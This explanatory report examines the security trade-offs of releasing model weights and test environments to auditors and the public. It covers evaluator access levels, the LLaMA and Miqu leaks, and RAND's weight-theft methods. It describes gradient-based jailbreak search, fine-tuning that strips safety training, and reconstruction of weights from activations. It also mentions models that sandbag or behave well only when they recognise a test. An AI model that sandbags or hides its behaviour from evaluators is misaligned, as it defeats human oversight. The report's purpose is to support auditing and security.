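# Security risks of releasing model weights and runnable environments to outside parties

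## What is handed over when a model leaves its developer?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned in training. Most users never hold a copy of the model. They type into a website or an app, which sends the text to machines the developer controls and returns an answer. But developers also give out copies. A safety auditor may need to look inside a model, a company may want one on its own servers, and some developers put theirs on the internet for anyone to download. An outside party may also receive a packaged environment in which to run or test the model, either along with the model or instead of it.

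Outside parties can analyze a copy of a model in ways that an online service does not allow. But thieves can steal the copy, its holder can remove the safeguards, someone can tamper with it in transit, and running it can endanger the host machine. The stakes are highest for models at or just behind the frontier of capability, where outside scrutiny is most valuable and a leak would do the most harm. The size of each risk depends first on what the developer hands over.

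### The parts of a model, and which of them travel

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines a model's weights as the numerical parameters that determine what output it produces from a given input. On their own, the weights are only a long list of numbers. The architecture specifies the calculation, including how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and which numbers multiply which. Inference code is the program that loads the weights and performs the calculation. Configuration files hold smaller settings, such as the vocabulary used to split text into tokens (word fragments) and the longest text the model can take in. Somebody who has all of this can run the model on their own hardware without the developer knowing.

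Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the code to run it is rarely an obstacle because free inference software supports the common architectures. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with its developer and parties the developer chooses, and the architecture is often a trade secret. Someone who obtained only the weights would have to reconstruct some of the architecture and code to run the model.

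In a commercial service, filters screen prompts and answers, while staff and software check who the customers are and watch for abuse. These safeguards run on the developer's servers and stay there when the model leaves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each conversation, also stays behind, and the new holder writes their own. A developer can include a filter program in the package, but the holder decides whether to switch it on.

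Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so every copy of the model has that training. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data also affects every copy, because each one lacks whatever the model failed to learn as a result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend such filtering in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, so they slightly overstate the case when they call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release.

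Training data and training code usually stay with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most models called "open source" are therefore only open-weight. Recipients can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch or check what went into them.

### How big a copy is

The size of a weight file follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

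A parameter is one learned number. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes (16 bits) each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive from an electronics shop.

The file sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, match the formula. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the model at 810 gigabytes in its original 16-bit form and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Storing each number with fewer bits, which engineers call quantization, shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

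Running the model is much harder than storing it. The weights have to be loaded into the memory of specialised processors (GPUs), and Solaiman and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit version needs 11 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Very long inputs need another 123 gigabytes of working memory and a twelfth processor. They estimate that the GPUs alone would cost $300,000 or more. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This inference is reasonable but limited, because cloud companies rent such processors by the hour, and the cost of hardware doesn't limit who can keep a copy of the weights or pass one on.

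### Weight files, containers and test environments

A weight file in a well-designed format contains only data and does nothing until a program reads it. A container image is a package of software that is ready to run. It holds a program, the libraries the program needs, the surrounding system files, and a record of the command that starts the program. A running instance of the image is called a container. It has its own isolated view of the machine but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so it uses fewer resources than a virtual machine but is less strongly isolated.

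People ship containers because inference software depends on particular versions of dozens of libraries. A recipient who installs them by hand may get an error or, worse, slightly different answers with no error. A container image preserves the versions its author used. FABRIC, a network testbed for computer scientists, offers a typical package for running a language model. It combines vLLM, which does the inference, with LiteLLM, which lets other programs call the model in the same format as OpenAI's service, and a web server that encrypts the traffic. A script checks which GPUs are available and picks a model that will fit. Packagers often leave the weights out of the image because of their size and have the program load them from a separate folder when it starts.

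Other runnable environments contain no model. In a test of hacking skill, for example, one container holds a server with a deliberate flaw, a second holds the tools an attacker would use, and a scoring script checks whether anyone has retrieved a secret string from the server. The model being tested runs elsewhere, perhaps on the developer's own machines, and sends commands to the environment. A training environment works the same way, except that the score goes back to the developer's training program, which uses it to adjust the model's weights.

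Releasing a runnable model gives the recipient its weights. Releasing a test environment reveals the tasks and often the answers, and the recipient's machine executes whatever commands the model generates. A developer that would never release its weights may still publish test environments freely.

### The range of release

Several arrangements exist between keeping a model fully private and releasing it for public download, and they differ mainly in who controls the machine that holds the weights.

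The most familiar form of access is the online service, which anyone with an account can use. Customers send requests to Anthropic's Claude, for instance, through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Some services also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on their own data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example. The altered weights stay on the developer's servers.

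A service can also expose a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, runs large models on a shared supercomputer for academic researchers. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that users can examine and modify every step of a model's internal computation, and the *NDIF resilient ecosystem* page says they do so "without taking custody of the weights". NDIF hosts only open models. Anthropic has tried something narrower with Claude, a closed model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* describes a trial in which selected developers could turn some of Claude's internal features up or down.

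OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, is an example of a supervised copy. Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August, o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that scientists from three nuclear security laboratories share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* promised that company researchers with security clearances would selectively review use cases and advise on safety.

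Google sells copies of its Gemini models under contract. They have been generally available since August 2025 on Google Distributed Cloud, where they run inside the customer's own data centre, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an air-gapped version, cut off from outside networks, on hardware that Google supplies, and a connected version whose software Google manages. Samsung SDS is a customer, and Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* lists several Singapore government agencies and the telecoms company KDDI among the early ones. Whether such a customer could read the weights off the machine depends on protections such as secure enclaves, which keep data encrypted in memory. *Beyond the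 Binary* (2026) proposes a similar channel for the riskiest models in science, with downloads only for credentialed researchers.

The most open form of release is the public download, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Some publishers set conditions on access. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, users often only have to agree to share a username and email address, though some publishers want more information or acceptance of specific terms. Such conditions give the publisher a record of who got access but keep almost nobody out. Licence terms are not much more effective. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited. Publishers also cannot take a model back. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol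 designed so that no single party controls it.

Both individuals and institutions download public models, and some institutions then host them for other users. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory serves Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss models to scientists across the US national laboratories.

One model can occupy several of these positions. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, the main case in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), and Alibaba also sells access to the same models as a managed service. Z.AI widened access to GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened wider access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

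### Access levels for evaluators

The location of a model's weights does not determine how much an outsider can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels for evaluators, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get about it, and how long they have. Black-box access means seeing only outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or some ability to adjust them, and white-box access gives full access to the internals.

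| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, versions from different points in training, a version without refusal training, the option to turn filters off | Minimal: system prompt, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
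| AL2 | Grey-box: all of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks each token, the probabilities of output tokens, the filters' responses | Substantial: also tool configurations, run-time settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: all of AL2, plus full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator specifies | Comprehensive: also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

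Activations are the intermediate values inside the model as it processes a text. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result, and logits are the raw scores the model gives every possible next token. Based on their own reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

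An evaluator can have AL3 access without holding a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer white-box tools through an API while keeping the parameters on its own servers. Conversely, someone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect every activation but falls short of AL3, because they get no internal test reports and usually no breakdown of the training data.

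The access outside evaluators get falls well short of the scale. In January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, and two outside groups had recently had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 days in AL1. In May, Apollo Research was still asking developers for activations, and for model versions in which an evaluator can suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested (*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, 2026).

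### Who is at risk

A developer that hands over a model's weights could lose control of an expensive asset. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models on the order of tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model for almost nothing.

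The recipient runs software that someone else wrote on machines that may hold the recipient's own secrets. The recipient also becomes a more attractive target. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that when frontier AI work is done alongside a nuclear laboratory's research systems, an intruder seeking commercial AI secrets could obtain intelligence about nuclear-adjacent capabilities.

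Members of the public sign no contract, but they bear the harm if somebody misuses a copy of the model. That person need not be an expert, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download.

An arrangement that protects one party can leave another exposed. A malicious container harms the recipient and may not affect the developer at all. Theft of a closed model harms the developer immediately, and the public later if the thief misuses the copy or passes it on. Once a developer publishes its weights, they can no longer be stolen, and the risk of misuse falls mainly on the public.

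## What can outsiders learn from a copy that an online service does not show them?

Developers accept some of these risks because evaluators cannot answer some important questions about a model from its outputs alone. An evaluator using an ordinary online service can write prompts, collect the answers and count the bad ones. This finds many problems, but the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and even after trying a million, the evaluator knows only what the model did in those trials.

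*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that outside auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read outputs. Prompting can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of prompts can prove that there are none without further assumptions about the model. The paper also raises practical problems. Auditors' prompts reflect their own guesses about where trouble lies. Auditors who see only the final output cannot study the filters separately from the model. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

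Developers can let evaluators turn off the filters without exposing any internals, and even AL1, the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues define, allows this. Analyses that compute something from the weights are a stronger reason for deeper access.

### Searching for failures with gradients

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether some string of 20 tokens, added to the end of a harmful request, would make a model comply. The evaluator picks an opening for the answer that would signal compliance, such as "Sure, here is how", and measures how probable the model makes it:

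log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt with the added string, y is the target opening, and yₜ is its t-th token. The evaluator looks for the string that maximizes this number. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change a single token of the string. An evaluator with a text-only service has to try them one at a time. An evaluator with gradients can estimate how much each change would help by running the model forwards once and backwards once. The evaluator then tests the few hundred most promising changes, keeps the best and repeats the process.

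The estimates are rough because text comes in whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. This makes gradient attacks harder on language models than on image models. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models, but they argue that gradient searches find different failures. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

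Keeping gradients secret doesn't protect a closed model from adversarial strings. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running the search on an open model and then trying the resulting strings on the closed one. An auditor can use the same method, but a search on the closed model itself would probably find more strings.

An evaluator can also attack a model by altering its activations instead of its prompt, which researchers call a latent-space attack. Activations vary smoothly, so gradient-based methods work well on them. Casper and colleagues argue that if a model behaves safely under such attacks, an auditor can be more confident about its worst-case behaviour. When they wrote, the evidence that this resistance carries over to ordinary inputs came from image models. A successful latent-space attack is harder to interpret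 than a successful prompt, since there may be no prompt that produces the same activations.

A developer can provide some of the benefit by sharing only the probabilities of output tokens, which gives away much less than a copy. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with token probabilities can use the formula above to calculate the chance of that answer in a single run. The calculation covers only the exact wording the tester thought of, but Charnock and colleagues point out that probabilities make capability estimates less noisy in general, so evaluators need fewer samples.

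### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To build a lie detector, for instance, an evaluator would record the activations while the model gives answers known to be honest or dishonest, fit the probe to them, and check it on new cases. If the probe works, the model's internals carry information about honesty, whether or not the answers reveal it.

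Casper and colleagues illustrate the idea with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor may worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Using prompts alone, the auditor can only compare examples, but access to the model's internal activations makes it possible to test whether any classifier can predict the user's stated politics from them. If none can, the model has nothing to base the different treatment on.

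That would be strong evidence, but auditors will seldom get it. A capable model that has just read "I am a conservative" almost certainly represents the fact somewhere, and a probe that fails to find it may be too weak. Probes are more useful for detecting something than for ruling it out. Charnock and colleagues suggest using them to catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Someone who sees only outputs can't tell a sandbagged answer from an honest mistake.

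A probe shows that information is present, and researchers have to change the activations to learn whether the model uses it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, describe two ways to do this. In an ablation, the researcher sets part of the model's activations to zero or to their average and watches what happens to the output. In path patching, the researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Steering, which Anthropic tried out with selected developers, adds a chosen direction to the activations:

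h′ = h + αv

The vector v represents a concept, and α sets how strongly to steer the model toward it. An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test can subtract the vector for "this is a test" and run the test again. Apollo Research has requested models with suppressible test awareness for the same purpose.

These methods were immature when Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers in 2023. One interviewee was fairly confident that no line of interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) was advanced enough to support confident claims about safety. Another compared the field to neuroscience and its slow progress in explaining the brain.

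### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden capabilities

Training a model to refuse a request does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to fulfil it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator can do the same thing on purpose. They collect example questions xᵢ with full answers yᵢ, and adjust the weights θ to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

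L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

After the extra training, evaluators repeat the original test. If the score jumps, the first result reflected the model's tendency to refuse, and a report based on prompts alone would have called a dangerous model safe. Evaluators who can write their own loss function have more control over the training. For example, they could add a term that penalises refusals or one that preserves the model's general skills.

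Fine-tuning may have taught the model something new instead of revealing an ability it already had. Bucknall and Trager note that the method matters most to someone who thinks fine-tuning draws out existing abilities. The size and content of the training set help to show which has happened. A few hundred examples of answering directly, none of them about viruses, cannot teach a model virology. The distinction matters less when judging the danger of a leak, because a thief can also train the model on new material.

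Outsiders can fine-tune a model without a copy if the developer offers fine-tuning through an API. But if the service rejects harmful training examples, they cannot test how training on those examples changes the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for unfiltered fine-tuning at their middle access level.

### Testing without the developer watching

When evaluators use a developer's service, the developer can log every prompt and decides which version of the model answers. It could also train the next version on the test questions. Even if the developer is honest, evaluators may not know what they are testing. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the developer had not, which made the explanation irrelevant. Wei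 and colleagues declined to compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not find out whether instruction training was the only difference between them.

An evaluator with a copy can keep the test questions private and knows that the weights stay the same between runs. The developer has less opportunity to publish only the flattering runs, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise. Long-lasting access to one version also lets other people repeat the results. But a copy does not prove that the developer serves the same model to its customers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer on that or rely on technical proof.

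### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager asked what access safety researchers use and what they want. They collected 66 papers in April 2023, starting with the publications of five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them, and they interviewed 12 researchers. The papers reached their models in these ways:

| Research area | The researchers' own organisation's model | API | Open model | A mixture |
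|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models honest and helpful) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring capabilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (withstanding attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. The sample favours AI company employees, who wrote 37 of the papers, so it probably understates how often other researchers had to rely on an API alone. But the pattern fits the research, since alignment papers usually involved fine-tuning and interpretability papers involved activations.

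Seven interviewees, all from universities, said that access decided which projects they took on. Seven also mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which a researcher cannot study on a small open model. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words and then continuing the conversation with x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, while the open models of the time struggled. Eight interviewees complained about missing information, such as how the developer had trained a model or even which model was answering. One said that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

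Even so, Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API instead of asking developers to release weights. The API would give researchers more information about each model, raw token scores, a choice of sampling methods, and the ability to fine-tune. It would also keep old versions available and include families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

### Do any of these analyses require the weights?

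Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for a service that goes further than this, letting an auditor run any analysis on a model but not copy its parameters. In their comparison of audit techniques, this access supports every attack, interpretability method and form of fine-tuning that full access supports. The following table lists what such a service would have to offer and what an evaluator could still do more easily with a copy.

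| Analysis | What the service must offer | Remaining advantage of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients for a target the evaluator chooses | No limit on the number of runs except the evaluator's hardware |
| Probing | Activations, or a way to train a probe on the server | Raw values from every layer |
| Steering and ablation | Changes to activations in the middle of a run | Changes at points the service's designers did not foresee |
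| Fine-tuning | Unfiltered training with the evaluator's own loss function | The developer never sees the training data |
| Private testing | Hardware that hides the tests from the developer | No need to trust the developer's hardware |

NDIF already offers academics much of this on open models. A closed model is harder, because detailed access to activations can reveal the weights. Many steps inside a model are plain matrix multiplications,

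y = Wh

where h goes in, y comes out and W is a block of weights. Someone who can read both h and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. If h has 16,384 entries, as in the main layers of Llama 3.1 405B, then 16,384 independent examples are enough in principle. Every token of a text supplies one, so a document of roughly 12,000 words could suffice, though rounding errors would make the job harder in practice. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and call the design of a service that is flexible, comprehensive and secure an open research problem.

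A service can leak less by keeping the raw numbers on the server. Researchers can train a probe without ever seeing the activations, according to Bucknall and Trager. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors write code against a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. They also suggest bringing auditors to the developer's premises, as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how well such arrangements would work. One thought researchers could map some of a model's structure without seeing the numbers, while another thought any useful service would reveal much of the architecture.

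Holding the weights is mostly a convenience for running the calculations. It matters more for an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator can try a new method without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot end the work by closing an account.

### What a copy leaves out

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the documentation, code, training data and internal test results that usually stay with the developer. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The developer's code can also spare auditors the search for the right fine-tuning settings, which can take weeks or months.

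In 2026, Charnock and colleagues built on this, arguing that model access, information and time cannot replace one another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour, is very hard to find with prompts, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset. White-box tools are of limited use to an evaluator with only a few days. Charnock and colleagues estimate that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, and usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. They also argue that better access would reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, which gives developers their own reason to want it.

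They consider their middle level, AL2, clearly within reach for today's frontier companies. Developers have already offered parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government AI institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. The companies have been less forthcoming with test results. OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but this gave METR much less information than the results themselves would have.

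### Have limited tests been enough?

Developers can reply that outsiders have produced most of their useful findings through limited access. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google made the related argument that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It also fails to address most of their argument, because a language model's source code reveals little about its behaviour. The weights determine that behaviour, and gradients, probes and fine-tuning all use them.

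The broader reply has some support. Bucknall and Trager concluded that basic sampling was enough for many 2023 evaluations, and one of their interviewees said that people who looked only at inputs and outputs could still make plenty of easy discoveries. But past findings are a poor guide to what deeper access would add. Outsiders found most things with prompts partly because they had no other access. Some black-box successes also depended on someone having weights, such as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 that were first developed on an open model.

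Open models allow a fairer comparison, since evaluators can use both approaches on the same system. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues as evidence that tampering with a model's internals or weights can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. They also cite 2025 work by Taylor and colleagues on using activations to detect sandbagging. This evidence favours deeper access, but it comes from open models. It is unknown how much outsiders would find in a closed frontier model whose developer has already run its own white-box tests.

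### New duties to admit outsiders

More outsiders will soon ask for access because governments have begun to expect outside checks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, with 20 business days counted as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must also let outsiders who monitor a model after release use the version with the fewest safety measures and read its written reasoning. The code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely, and Charnock and colleagues read it as leaving access to activations optional. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation, so the access needed depends on the test.

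Illinois has gone further on audits than any other US state. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 2028, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and governance, identify material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate. An auditor could do all of this with documents, interviews and logs, without access to activations or weights.

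Another provision of the Illinois law could bring outsiders closer to the model. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, so a developer that plans to give evaluators deep access will have to explain how it keeps that access secure. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators added rules on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information.

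The earliest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called its standards "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

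Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The commitments also do not mention access to model internals. Each company can therefore negotiate with its own auditor over how much to show, and an auditor could satisfy the accord just by testing the monitoring software and reading its logs.

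## How do weights leak or get stolen, and how hard is it to prevent?

Giving an auditor a copy of a closed model increases the risk that it gets out, because the recipient may pass it on or an intruder may steal it. A rival can also train a new model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. This doesn't require the weights, so securing them does not prevent it. Most of the security literature concerns intruders, but the two best-known leaks of leading models came from recipients.

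### Two leaks by recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a licence for noncommercial research and case-by-case approval of access for academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. A week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the model files on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

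The AI researcher Shawn Presser told the rest of the story in an interview transcript posted under the username shawwn (2023). Presser began downloading the leaked files over BitTorrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and found a working download link among the first files to arrive. Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had included it by accident. It delivered the weights from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 236 gigabytes, so downloading them all at that speed would take about 18 minutes. Presser publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes after that, Presser had put a complete copy on a storage service with free downloads.

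Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta asked GitHub to take down one user's copy for copyright infringement. Meta did not deny the leak, but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also said it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). In a June letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox on its own machines instead.

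Meta's vetting could confirm that an applicant was a real researcher, but not that the applicant would keep the files private. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link against its records, but identifying the leaker would not have recovered the weights. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model had ended up "in the worst place of all". Law-abiding members of the public still had little access, while anyone malicious who looked for the weights could get them.

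A model from the French company Mistral AI leaked in January 2024 after the company shared it with a much smaller group. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without explanation. It beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it.

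Mensch described the leaked file as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He apparently left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding their removal. Other users had already converted the weights back to 16 bits. As a commenter in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* thread pointed out, the conversion does not restore the precision lost in quantisation, so the leaked model was slightly worse than Mistral's best version of it.

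The employee who leaked the model worked for a customer Mistral had chosen, but Mistral had probably not chosen the employee. A developer that approves an institution is also trusting everyone there who can read the files. Mensch did not say whether the watermark helped identify the customer.

### More holders, more risk

Suppose each holder of a model has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year. Suppose also that the holders are independent, meaning that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. If p is the chance for one holder, the chance that at least one of n holders leaks is

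P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder of the weights has an independent 1% chance of leaking them or having them stolen, the chance that this happens to at least one holder is about 5% with 5 holders, 18% with 20 and 63% with 100. The 1% is arbitrary, because nobody has measured the real rate.

In practice, leaks at different holders are correlated. If all 20 run the same inference software, one flaw can expose them all. In the extreme case where they all leak or none does, 20 holders are no more likely to produce a leak than one. Even if leaks were independent, one holder could account for much of the risk. If 19 of the 20 each had a 0.5% chance of a leak and the last had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak would again be about 18%, but excluding the last holder would cut it to about 9%. The weakest holder may add even more risk in practice, because an attacker can look for it.

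The risk also depends on how long the auditor keeps the weights. If the risk is steady over time, deleting the copy after a month carries about a twelfth of the risk of keeping it for a year.

### How an intruder gets in

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods, grouped into nine families, that could help an attacker steal weights. RAND included a method if it found evidence of a real attack, if most experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

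| Family | Methods | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including "zero-days" that the software's maker doesn't yet know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords, using exposed credentials, extending access already gained |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws, planted backdoors or stolen secrets in the systems that check who may enter |
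| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Configuration mistakes, less secure extra copies, less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws or planted code in machine learning software, prompts that trigger code, reconstruction of weights from outputs, distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing into disconnected networks, reading signals that equipment gives off, wiretaps |
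| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, evaded entry checks, armed break-ins, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, services, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure through an organisation, approved access |

A developer that gives an auditor a copy of the weights may create one of the openings on this list, a less secure extra copy. RAND warns that a thief could steal the weights through such a copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. Strength against one family of attacks does not make up for weakness against another, so excellent software security does not protect against a bribed employee. Some attack tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

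RAND then scored how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker, assuming the target is a typical technology company with basic defences. According to its announcement of the study (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable states might have more than an 80% chance. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for leading state-level attackers.

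The scores summarise expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They also agreed that insiders were a major risk and that the AI-specific methods were very uncertain.

### Five levels of security

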